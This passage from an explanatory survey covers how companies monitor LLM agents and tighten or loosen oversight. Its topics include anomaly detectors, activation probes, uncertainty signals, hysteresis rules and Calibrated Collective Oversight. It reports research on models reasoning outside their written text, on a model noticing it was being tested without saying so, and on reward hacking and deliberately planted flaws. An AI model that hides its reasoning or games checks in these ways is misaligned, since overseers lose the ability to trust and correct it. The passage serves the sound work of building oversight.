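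The usual measure for such detectors is F1, which is high only if both the detection rate and precision (the share of flags that are correct) are high. On new trajectories from familiar kinds of task, the trained detector reached an F1 of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. Finding the exact step was harder, and the detector scored 53.8% on a test that required the right step and a roughly matching description of the fault. Untrained models scored below 10% on that test.

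To test the detector on unfamiliar work, Liu and colleagues trained a version without any tasks in which the agent acts in a physical or simulated space, and tested it on those tasks. Its F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% of a version trained on them, though its score for finding the faulty step was 38.3%, down from 52.5%. This is encouraging because the test included correct trajectories from the unfamiliar field, so a detector that flagged everything new would have done badly. But the faults were the same types as in training and were made by the same method, so the result doesn't show that the detector would recognise a new kind of fault.

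*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) presents a detector that learns only from good trajectories, so it is closer to an anomaly score in the strict sense. One part of the network checks whether the plan fits the task. Another compresses the sequence of steps into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the sequence from them, which it does less accurately when the sequence is unlike the training examples. For the tests, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into good trajectories. In a task about a customer's phone plan, for example, it added a search for new apps to download.

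The detector's F1 on these artificial anomalies was 0.92. General-purpose detectors managed at most 0.69 because they averaged all the steps, so one bad step made little difference. F1 fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten.

Advani also tested the detector on failures that other researchers had collected, which differ from the artificial ones. It flagged 86% of 3,802 trajectories from a security test and 92% of 184 failures in systems with several agents. These collections contain no normal trajectories, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

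General language models can do the same job by reading and classifying each trajectory. Gemini Flash 1.5 reached an F1 of 0.95 on the artificial anomalies, slightly better than Advani's detector, but took about 0.6 seconds per trajectory compared with the detector's 0.03. Checking 10,000 trajectories a day would take it less than two hours of computing. The refund company could probably accept the delay, but it would be too long for an agent that acts many times a second.

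### When dangerous actions are rare

Advani's artificial test set had 1,000 good trajectories and 836 anomalous ones. The detector found 91% of the anomalies, and 94% of its flags were correct, which implies it flagged about 5% of the good trajectories. Anomalies make up a far smaller share of trajectories in a live deployment, so at the same detection and false-alarm rates, a smaller share of the flags would be correct.

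Suppose 10 of the refund company's 10,000 daily actions are dangerous, and its detector flags 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of harmless ones. It would flag 9 dangerous actions and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. In a test set that was half anomalous, like the one for TrajAD, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

The table shows how many dangerous actions staff would find in their 200 daily reviews if they chose at random among the flagged actions, with the detection rate fixed at 90%.

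| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Correct flags a day | Share of flags that are correct | Dangerous actions found in 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8.3% | 9 |
| 5% | 500 | 9 | 1.8% | 3.5 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.6 |
| No detector | None | None | None | 0.2 |

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector is well worth having even though nearly all its flags are wrong, because staff who review them find about 18 times as many dangerous actions as they would in a random sample of the same size. If a change in the world raises the false alarm rate to 30%, they find only about three times as many. Staff could do better by starting with the highest scores, if the score ranks actions correctly. They could also raise the threshold to keep the false alarm rate near 1%, but the detector would then miss more of the dangerous actions.

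The monitor's overall false alarm rate could plausibly jump to about 30%. This would happen if 27% of messages became as unfamiliar to it as Swahili was in the benchmark, and it flagged 98.4% of those and 5% of the rest. If 20 confirmed examples then worked as well as they did for Swahili, the rate would fall to less than 6%. The monitor is weakest until someone supplies those examples, but the number of flags can still serve as a signal, since a rise from 500 to 3,000 a day would immediately set off a drift detector.

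The share of bad actions also depends on what the agent is doing. In *MAADBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents on puzzles, fewer than 3% of verification steps were anomalous, compared with roughly 27 to 39% of steps that used tools. Most of these anomalies would not be dangerous in the refund company's sense. But if 30% of the company's 10,000 actions were faulty, the detector with the 5% false alarm rate would raise about 3,050 flags, and 89% of them would be correct. That would be about 15 times as many flags as its staff could review, and the sensible response would be to repair the agent or its tools.

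### Reading the model's internal activity

Trajectory detectors depend on what an agent writes and does, which may reveal less as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's researchers increasingly worry about reasoning that never appears in a model's text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

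A monitor can instead use activations, the numbers that a model computes in each layer as it works. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) recorded activations on a set of trusted examples, then used the same formula, the Mahalanobis distance, to measure how far new activations were from the average in each layer.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes tracking how activations change from one layer to the next. The method divides each change by its normal variation, so a small shift in a usually stable number can count more than a large shift in one that varies widely. For example, a shift of 0.5 in a number that normally varies by 0.1 contributes 5 standard deviations, while a shift of 1 in a number that normally varies by 2 contributes only half of one. The monitor combines all layers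 because the most informative ones differ between model families.

Other monitors, such as probes, look for a particular behaviour instead of anything unusual. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise one pattern in a model's activations. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and probes that detect it while the model is running. Such a probe could catch an agent that starts cheating after a tool breaks, but it isn't designed to detect the broken tool.

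Researchers at Anthropic have also trained models to translate activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one copy of a language model describes a set of activations in words and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations, but nothing in training directly requires it to be truthful. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested but hadn't written this down.

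According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text now help Anthropic monitor deployed models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. A company that uses a language model only through a supplier's service has no access to the activations, so it has to rely on whatever monitoring the supplier provides.

Even full access to the agent's internal activity would not reveal Wednesday's new refund rule, because that activity also stays the same if the agent hasn't heard of the rule.

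## Does an agent's uncertainty warn before it fails?

An agent's uncertainty is a fairly good guide to failure once the agent has finished, but usually a poor one while it is still working. The refund company would like to know that its agent is unsure before the agent sends any money, and it could check the uncertainty of each action without first collecting weeks of normal data.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

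If a customer with two open orders writes "please cancel my order", the agent can't know which order the customer means, however well it knows the company's rules. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity in the task. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as when a customer asks for a refund on an order from the failed supplier and the agent hasn't seen the store-credit rule.

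Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. The agent should ask the first customer what they mean, but for the second it should look up the rule or pass the case to someone who knows it. The difference also matters for a trigger that tightens oversight. Customers write ambiguous messages every day, so a rise in epistemic uncertainty is better evidence that the world has changed than a rise in ambiguity.

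In theory, a company can separate the two kinds by comparing the predictions of several models:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer and $\theta$ is one of the models. $H$ is entropy, which is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. The left side is the uncertainty of the models' averaged prediction. On the right, the first term is the average uncertainty within each model (aleatoric), and the second is the disagreement between models (epistemic).

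If two models each give cash and store credit a 50% chance, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model gives cash a 100% chance and the other gives store credit a 100% chance, the average is still 50–50 and the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic because it comes entirely from the disagreement between the models.

A deployed language model is a single model, so the disagreement term is zero and the formula treats all uncertainty as chance, even when the model lacks a fact. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as several lightly modified copies of the model.

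The separation is even harder with agents. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that a single step often has several valid actions. The refund agent might start by looking up the order or by asking for a photo. If both are fine, the model divides its probability between them and looks as unsure as if it didn't know what to do.

An agent can also become more confident without learning anything new. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early mistake enters the agent's history, and the agent treats it as fact in later steps. If the agent guesses at step 2 that the customer means the older order, it may be quite sure by step 5 that it should cancel that one.

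### Ways to measure uncertainty

The simplest measure is stated confidence, for which the agent writes down how sure it is.

Other measures use the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next token (a short piece of text). Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across these tokens. Perplexity summarises the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. If each of those tokens had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as though the model had chosen between two equally likely options every time.

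A company can also ask the agent the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring their spread, so "cash back" and "a refund to your card" count as one answer. If six of eight answers mean store credit and two mean cash, the semantic entropy is 0.81 bits. The company can also ask several different models and measure how much they disagree.

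| Measure | What it needs | Main problem for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One extra line of output per step | Models tend to be overconfident |
| Token entropy and perplexity | The model's token probabilities | Suppliers of the strongest models often don't provide them |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Several answers at each step | The expense grows with the length of the task |
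| Disagreement among models | Several models | Models with similar training can share the same mistake |

If the refund company sampled five answers at each of ten steps, it would pay for 50 answers instead of 10. It also couldn't repeat a whole run to check whether the result was the same, because each repeat might pay the customer again.

Oh and colleagues tested the measures that need less compute on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. The retail version resembles the refund company's work. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, stated confidence, token entropy and a related token measure predicted failure with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.60. With Kimi-K2.5, the AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. But these scores average the agent's uncertainty over the whole run, which can hide a useful signal at a single step.

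### When does the warning come?

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertainty signals improve as an agent works. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The 646 questions came from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart require persistent web searching, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level academic questions. Each model attempted each question eight times, for almost 26,000 runs in total. In each run, the model could search the web or open pages up to 80 times, and it gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step.

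At the end of a run, the agent's last stated confidence predicted failure well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It usually did better than token measures, and better than agreement among the eight runs except on the exam questions. But halfway through a run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

The table shows how this affects a trigger that flags a run when the agent's stated confidence falls below a threshold. About 62% of runs failed, so flagging every run would be right about 62% of the time.

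| Flag a run if confidence is below | Failures caught, halfway | Flags that are correct, halfway | Failures caught, at the end | Flags that are correct, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 68% | 46% | 95% |
| 90% | 96% | 64% | 76% | 88% |

With the 90% threshold, the trigger would flag about 93% of runs at the halfway point, including most of those that went on to succeed. The agents were also far too confident. Halfway through, their stated confidence averaged 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

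In the main experiments, the researchers asked the agent how likely its next step was to find useful information, not how likely its final answer was to be right. This could have made the early signal look weaker than it is, but the pattern was the same when they asked one model about its final answer on two of the benchmarks. However, the test was easier than live monitoring, because the researchers worked out the halfway point after each run had ended, and that point would be unknown during a live run.

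### Why early doubt means so little

Li, Yu and colleagues propose that early confidence is a poor guide because agents keep changing direction, which they call path switching. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, then combined the two. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over these searches. The early doubt was about searches the agent would soon abandon, and its confidence rose to 95% once the combined search led to the right man.

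The researchers looked for phrases such as "try a different approach" and found at least one switch of approach in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence was almost unrelated to whether the final answer was right before the last switch, but moderately related five steps after it. Hard questions could have produced this pattern by causing both more switches and less reliable confidence, so the researchers also compared questions of similar difficulty. On hard questions, the AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps later, and rose by a similar amount on medium and easy ones.

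This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because five steps after the last switch the agent is also five steps closer to finishing, and confidence might improve near the end for other reasons. A live monitor also can't wait for the last switch, since nobody knows at the time whether another will follow.

Path switching would also explain why combining signals didn't help. The researchers tried six ways of summarising confidence over time, and the best raised the AUROC at the halfway point only from 0.60 to 0.62. They also trained classifiers on five measures together, and none beat stated confidence alone. All five measures describe the agent's current search, so none shows whether the agent will find a better one later.

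### Warnings that come too late

A late warning is good enough for work that the agent can redo. Li, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of using an agent's confidence. A method from Zhang and colleagues makes the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. The other method lets the agent finish, then restarts the task if the final confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers for both models tested, on all three benchmarks.

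If the refund agent writes a report on why parcels go missing and ends with a confidence of 40%, the company only has to pay for a second attempt. But if the agent pays a refund at step 4 and then spends six more steps updating the account and writing to the customer, a warning at step 10 comes too late to stop the payment. The company could move the payment to the end, so that the agent finishes its checks and states its final confidence before doing anything irreversible. However, some tasks need an irreversible action in the middle, such as cancelling one order to free the stock for another.

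Early warnings are probably hard to get on research tasks, because searching the web changes nothing and an agent can freely abandon a bad idea. When Li, Yu and colleagues tested three of the models on command-line tasks, where each action can alter files, only half of the runs contained a switch. Stated confidence at the halfway point had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. The refund agent's actions also change things, so its early confidence might be more useful than a research agent's. But the results on simulated retail customers were weak, so this may not hold.

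A coding agent may predict its own success as well before it starts a task as after it finishes. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. The estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, though the difference wasn't always significant. The predicted success rates were still badly wrong, and some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%.

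### Is stated confidence better than counting steps?

Lin and colleagues compared an agent's stated confidence with the number of steps it had taken. Their paper is mainly a survey that sorts 120 studies by the source of uncertainty, the method of estimating it and the stage of the agent's work. It also reports new experiments, the longest of which used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent has 50 steps to complete a chore.

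| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 512 | 416 |
| Success rate | 51% | 32% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| AUROC of step count | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| Stated confidence minus actual success, first ten steps | −12 points | +30 points |
| Stated confidence minus actual success, last ten steps | +42 points | +83 points |

The step count predicted failure well because successful runs finished early and failing ones ran longer. Llama's stated confidence was misleading, since it tended to be higher in runs that failed. Both models were most overconfident near the end, when a monitor would most need an accurate signal.

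On short question-answering tasks, by contrast, stated confidence ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs better than step count did. Gemini averaged only 2.7 steps per run, so step count was no better than guessing. For Qwen2.5-32B, the study found no reliable difference between the two measures. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B but was more overconfident.

A step counter is a sensible first signal for the refund company because it needs no access to the model. If most refunds take 10 steps, a run that has reached 40 is worth checking.

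### Repetition, stagnation and conflicting feedback

An agent in trouble often repeats itself, stops making progress or ignores an error message. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, present a method called RUPA that uses these signs. It links each step to the earlier steps that bear on it and calculates a risk score:

$$R_t = U_t + H_t$$

$U_t$ is the current step's own uncertainty, which comes from token entropy when the agent writes and from errors or empty results when a tool returns output. $H_t$ is the risk inherited from earlier steps. A step inherits more risk when it repeats an earlier action than when it only follows one, and an earlier step's influence shrinks by a fifth with each further step.

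Suppose the payment program returns an error and the refund agent tries again with the same details. The second attempt may have low entropy because the agent is copying what it just wrote. RUPA still gives the attempt a high score because it repeats an action that just failed.

The researchers tested RUPA with six open-weight models on customer service, command-line work and general research tasks. It had the best average AUROC for every model, but beat the next best method by only 0.01 to 0.05. The averages varied much more between models, from 0.58 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.86 for Gemma 4 31B. A company that checked the signal on one model would therefore have to check it again whenever its supplier switched to another.

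In a test with one model on two of the benchmarks, RUPA also did better than the other methods when given only the first part of a run. The researchers used the same settings for RUPA across models and tasks, which suggests that it doesn't need careful tuning for each one. They didn't test what happens when conditions change during a deployment.

An outside observer can detect the same signs. In one set of runs, Li, Yu and colleagues had a second language model watch for repeated failed searches. At the halfway point, its warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence.

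### A hard task or a failing run?

Some studies report much better early warnings. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.94 for warnings based on patterns in agents' behaviour. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used probes that read a model's internal activity, and in a crafting game they predicted failure after one round with scores of 0.81 and 0.86. On a shopping task, however, the probes started near chance for one model.

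In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue that such scores can mostly reflect how hard the tasks are. In their example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the easier task a 10% risk of failure, and every run of the harder task a 90% risk, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Yet it uses no information about what the agent does, and it can't distinguish successful runs of a task from failed ones.

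In the large collections of runs the researchers examined, more than 99.93% of the comparisons used to calculate the usual AUROC were between runs of different tasks or by different models. A predictor based only on how often each model failed each task scored up to 0.945. When the researchers compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. They estimate that stopping runs early saves resources only when this score reaches about 0.84 to 0.93.

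Training may improve early warnings, but the evidence is mixed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training an agent to forecast its own result raised this same-task score by 0.27 at the start of a text-based game. The gain shrank to 0.07 over the first three steps, and there was no detectable gain in a second environment.

Predicting difficulty is still useful for oversight. If the refund company knows that requests about the failed supplier often go wrong, it can require approval for all of them without predicting which ones will fail. But a predictor learns how hard a task is from past results, and those results may no longer hold after the world changes.

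### Does calibration survive a change of setting?

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that actions with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time. A company can correct an overconfident agent by comparing its past stated confidence with the results. This correction is useful in new conditions only if the relationship between confidence and success stays the same.

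Measurements so far suggest an agent's uncertainty often doesn't warn before it fails. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) tested how well a trained confidence estimator transfers to other sets of questions. Its AUROC was about 0.65 to 0.67 on two of the four sets, but 0.48 and 0.53 on the other two. Its confidence was off by 13 to 29 percentage points on average. The paper's own method, which adapts to the new runs, kept an average AUROC of 0.72 and an error of 7 points after further training changed the agent.

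A predictor can work well on new agents on average and still fail for particular models. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, applied a predictor trained on some coding agents to others. It did not fail widely, but it was persistently overconfident in two cases, by about 14 points when it predicted success for GPT-5-mini and 11 points when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither error reappeared on a second benchmark, though the evidence there was too thin to settle whether the errors were general.

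Studies of single answers are somewhat more encouraging. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a separate confidence model trained on mathematics problems also worked on factual questions, though it transferred less well to models whose training had changed them more. *CALIBER* (2026) reports improvements that carried over to new questions, but some miscalibration remained. But one method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) was well calibrated on familiar data, yet did worse than raw token probabilities when the researchers moved it between two sets of mathematics problems.

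Labelled examples from the new conditions can restore much of the lost calibration. In *VLAConf* (2026), a robot's confidence stayed useful under different lighting, objects and camera positions after the researchers recalibrated it for each group of changes, although a few overconfident failures remained. Lin and colleagues found that even 25 labelled runs usually improved calibration on their question-answering task. At the refund company, one day's 200 reviews might be enough to recalibrate the agent's confidence.

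However, recalibration doesn't show which actions are wrong. Suppose the agent issues 5,000 refunds a day with a stated confidence of 99%, and the new store-credit rule makes 500 of them wrong. Recalibration would lower the confidence to about 89% for all 5,000, which would be accurate overall but wouldn't help reviewers find the 500.

### When the agent is confidently wrong

Confident mistakes are common even when an agent isn't deliberately misreporting its confidence. Lin and colleagues located the first mistake in each ALFWorld run, which came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models averaged about 85% confidence in the mistaken action. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got as close to its goal as it had been before the mistake, but it had used too many steps, and no more than a tenth of the runs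 succeeded.

Signs in the agent's behaviour can expose some of these failures. In the research runs where one model's token entropy was lowest, entropy predicted failure no better than guessing, while RUPA had an AUROC of about 0.85. Behavioural signs help when a mistake leads to errors, repeated actions or conflicting replies. Wednesday's wrong refunds and Friday's damaging edits lead to none of these and give the agent no reason to be uncertain, so a trigger based on uncertainty would not tighten oversight.

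An agent's stated confidence is more useful once reviewers have found the errors by other means. Suppose they find 12 errors in Wednesday's sample. If the agent was unsure about most of them, sending low-confidence refunds for approval would catch similar cases. If it was 99% sure about 10 of them, it is probably missing a fact, and staff should find out what has changed and tell the agent.

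## How should a signal set the level of oversight?

There should be one rule for tightening oversight in response to a signal and a stricter one for loosening it, and the thresholds should change as people find errors. The simplest design is a single fixed threshold. For example, the refund company might send staff every action with a stated confidence below 90%, or raise the oversight level whenever the share of missing-delivery requests is more than triple its usual value.

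### Two faults of a fixed threshold

People choose a threshold using data from before the change, so it can be too loose or too strict afterward. Suppose that when the company chose 90%, only 1% of the refunds above that line were wrong. Under the new store-credit rule, 10% of them are wrong, but the agent is as confident as before, so staff still see none of them. The monitor that flagged nearly all harmless messages in Swahili was too strict because its reference data contained none.

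The other fault appears when a signal stays close to the line. Suppose oversight loosens as soon as the share of missing-delivery requests drops below the line, and the share settles right at the line, at three times its usual value, with some random variation each hour. About half the hourly readings are above the line and half below, so the oversight level changes about 12 times a day. Each change leaves refunds stuck halfway through one process or the other.

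### Separate rules for tightening and release

A thermostat avoids this by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, a gap engineers call hysteresis. The company could similarly tighten oversight at three times the usual share and release it only below twice the usual share. If hourly readings typically vary by half the usual share, only about 2% of them fall below the release line, and the level of oversight now changes about once a day.

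A minimum holding time, which keeps oversight tight for a set period after each alarm, reduces switching further. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) draws on a result from control theory that a system stable in each of its settings by a common margin stays stable while switching between them if it remains in each one long enough on average. It also warns that a long reaction delay can turn a correction into a lasting oscillation. The refund company's oversight could oscillate this way if staff check each day's work the next morning. It would tighten on Thursday because of Wednesday's errors, then loosen on Friday because Thursday's closely supervised work turned out well. A holding time of several days would prevent this. It should delay only loosening, so that oversight can still tighten immediately.

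Buyers of manufactured goods have used such rules for decades. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets different conditions for each change in how strictly inspectors check batches from a supplier:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened inspection | Two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
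| Normal to reduced | At least ten batches in a row pass with few defects, and production is steady |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular or delayed |
| Tightened to a stop | Five batches in total fail under tightened inspection |

The condition about irregular production is a novelty trigger, because it ends light inspection before anyone finds a defect. After a stop, inspection resumes only once someone has taken corrective action. Another US military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, also requires the supplier to correct the cause of the defects before inspection returns from tightened to normal. Under the same rule, the refund company couldn't return to normal oversight after a run of good days if the account tool still deleted data.

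A release rule must also suit the agent's normal error rate. The refund company's rule requires 300 reviews in a row with fewer than three corrections. An agent back at its usual 1% error rate has only a 42% chance of passing on the first attempt. Allowing up to six corrections would raise that chance to 97%. An agent with a 6% error rate would still pass less than 0.1% of the time, provided the reviewers catch every error.

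The reviews should also cover the conditions that caused the alarm. After a supplier fails, for example, reviewing 300 ordinary refunds reveals little about how the agent treats that supplier's customers. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for agents that help run energy systems, requires evidence for more autonomy to come from rare operating conditions, not from accumulated running hours. It also requires the agent's autonomy to be rechecked whenever its tools or memory change.

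### Letting losses move the threshold

Better release rules don't solve the problem that people chose the thresholds before the change. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) present a way to continually adjust a system's caution in response to results. They tested it in simulations of a robot moving among pedestrians, a factory conveyor belt and automated share trading.

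A single number, $\lambda$, sets how cautious the system is. After each decision, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the number:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss that people are willing to accept and $\eta$ is the step size. (In the 2023 paper a higher $\lambda$ means bolder decisions, so the signs are reversed. In the version above, a higher $\lambda$ means more caution.)

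If $\eta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a full loss adds $0.3 \times 0.95 = 0.285$ to $\lambda$ and a safe step removes $0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.015$, so it takes 19 safe steps to undo one loss. The increases and decreases cancel out, and $\lambda$ settles, only when the loss rate is 5%, or one step in 20. When losses are more frequent, caution keeps rising.

The method requires that some setting of $\lambda$ be cautious enough to bring the average loss down to an acceptable level within a fixed number of steps. Lekeufack and colleagues call this condition "eventually safe". They allow for several steps because even a very careful robot may need time to change course.

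### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply this rule to AI agents. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, works as follows at each step:

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score $U$ for how useful it would be. One of them is a safe fallback $a_0$, such as passing the case to a person.
2. A group of overseers, which can be smaller language models, also score each action. Overseer $i$ gives action $a$ in situation $s$ the score $q_i(s,a)$.
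3. The system computes a penalty for departing from the fallback:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left|\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,\right|$$

4. It takes the action with the highest value of $U - \lambda\Delta$, and chooses the fallback if there is a tie.
5. It observes the loss and updates $\lambda$.

Suppose the refund company's fallback has a usefulness of 0.3 and paying a refund has a usefulness of 0.9. For a routine $12 refund, the overseers' scores barely differ from their scores for the fallback, and the penalty is 0.1. The agent pays as long as $0.9 - 0.1\lambda$ is greater than 0.3, so it pays until $\lambda$ reaches 6. For a $400 refund on an order from the failed supplier, the penalty is 0.5, so the case goes to staff once $\lambda$ reaches 1.2. As caution rises, the most worrying cases go to staff first.

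The penalty counts differences in either direction, so the system also penalises an action that the overseers consider safer than the fallback. The controller can also switch back and forth, like any rule with a single threshold. If $\lambda$ is 1 and one loss raises it to 1.285, the $400 refunds go to staff, but after six safe actions $\lambda$ is back below 1.2 and the agent can pay them again. The company would still need a holding time to limit this switching.

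#### Why the loss rate stays near the target

Adding up all the updates from step 0 to step $t$ gives an exact expression for the average loss $\hat{R}_t$:

$$\hat{R}_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0}{\eta\,(t+1)}$$

The average can stay far above the target only if $\lambda$ keeps growing. But there is some level $\bar\lambda$ at which the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the system always chooses the fallback. Overman and Bayati assume that the fallback causes no loss, so $\lambda$ can't rise more than one step above $\bar\lambda$. If it also starts no higher than that, then

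$$\hat{R}_t \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

With $\bar\lambda = 6$, $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\eta = 0.3$ and a 5% target, the average loss is at most 26% after 100 actions, 7.1% after 1,000 and 5.2% after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an opponent chooses, so it covers concept drift as well as new inputs.

The guarantee depends on assumptions about the fallback and the overseers. Passing a case to staff is harmless only if they have time to decide it carefully. The overseers must also score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback, because no value of $\lambda$ can block an action whose penalty is zero.

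The quality of the overseers determines how much autonomy the agent loses. Suppose they haven't heard of Wednesday's store-credit rule, so they give wrong cash refunds a penalty of only 0.1. The controller can then stop these refunds only by raising $\lambda$ to 6, which also sends every routine refund to staff. The loss rate still falls, but the agent loses most of its autonomy.

### How well does it work?

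Overman and Bayati set target rates of 5, 10 and 15% for avoidable ethical violations in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that present moral choices. In one game the actual rates were 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the unconstrained agent. They suggest that 100 steps were too few to reach the strictest target. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much in-game reward as it did without constraints.

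The test on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, was harder. A coding agent wrote three solutions to each problem, and the most thorough one had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate security flaw. The fallback was the least thorough solution, which never contained a deliberate flaw. Ten weaker overseers saw each solution and a few files from the project.

| Rule | Flawed solutions chosen | Problems solved | Solved by a random mix with the same rate of flaws |
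|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% | |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Unconstrained | 55.0% | 29.0% | |

The rates of flawed solutions are close to the targets, but the update rule pushes them there even if the overseers' scores are poor. The number of problems solved is a better test of the overseers' judgment, and on this measure the method did only slightly better than chance. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows what would happen if a company used the unconstrained choice for a random share of problems and the fallback for the rest. At the 5% target, the overseers' advice produced two or three extra solutions out of 300.

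The method's response to sudden change is more impressive. In another experiment, the chance of a flaw jumped from 20% to 80% after 100 problems and returned to 20% after 200. With a 5% target, flaws got through at rates of 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8% in the three phases, and the rates stayed within about two points of the target for all the targets tested. An alternative method, in which the overseers voted and the passing score was refitted to all past data, let through 18.2% in the middle phase. The 100 problems before the jump slowed its response, much as a year of good results slows a monitor that averages over its whole history.

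### Responding to harm or to novelty

This controller responds only to harm, so it needs no novelty detector. A surge in unusual requests doesn't raise $\lambda$ if the agent handles them well, whereas a novelty trigger would send those requests to staff, who would have little to correct.

The drawback is that oversight tightens only after something has gone wrong. Suppose the refund company sets a 2% error target and updates $\lambda$ using its 200 random reviews a day. On Thursday, staff find 12 errors in Wednesday's sample. The target allows four, so $\lambda$ rises by at least $0.3 \times (12 - 4) = 2.4$, enough to send the $400 refunds to staff. By then, the agent has already issued a full day's wrong refunds.

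This method handles Friday's account tool less well. The tool raises the agent's error rate only from 1% to 2%, which equals the target, so $\lambda$ does not tend to rise, even though some of the lost data may be irreplaceable. The company could count a deleted record as a loss of 1 and a wrong refund as only 0.1, but it would have to know beforehand which errors are serious.

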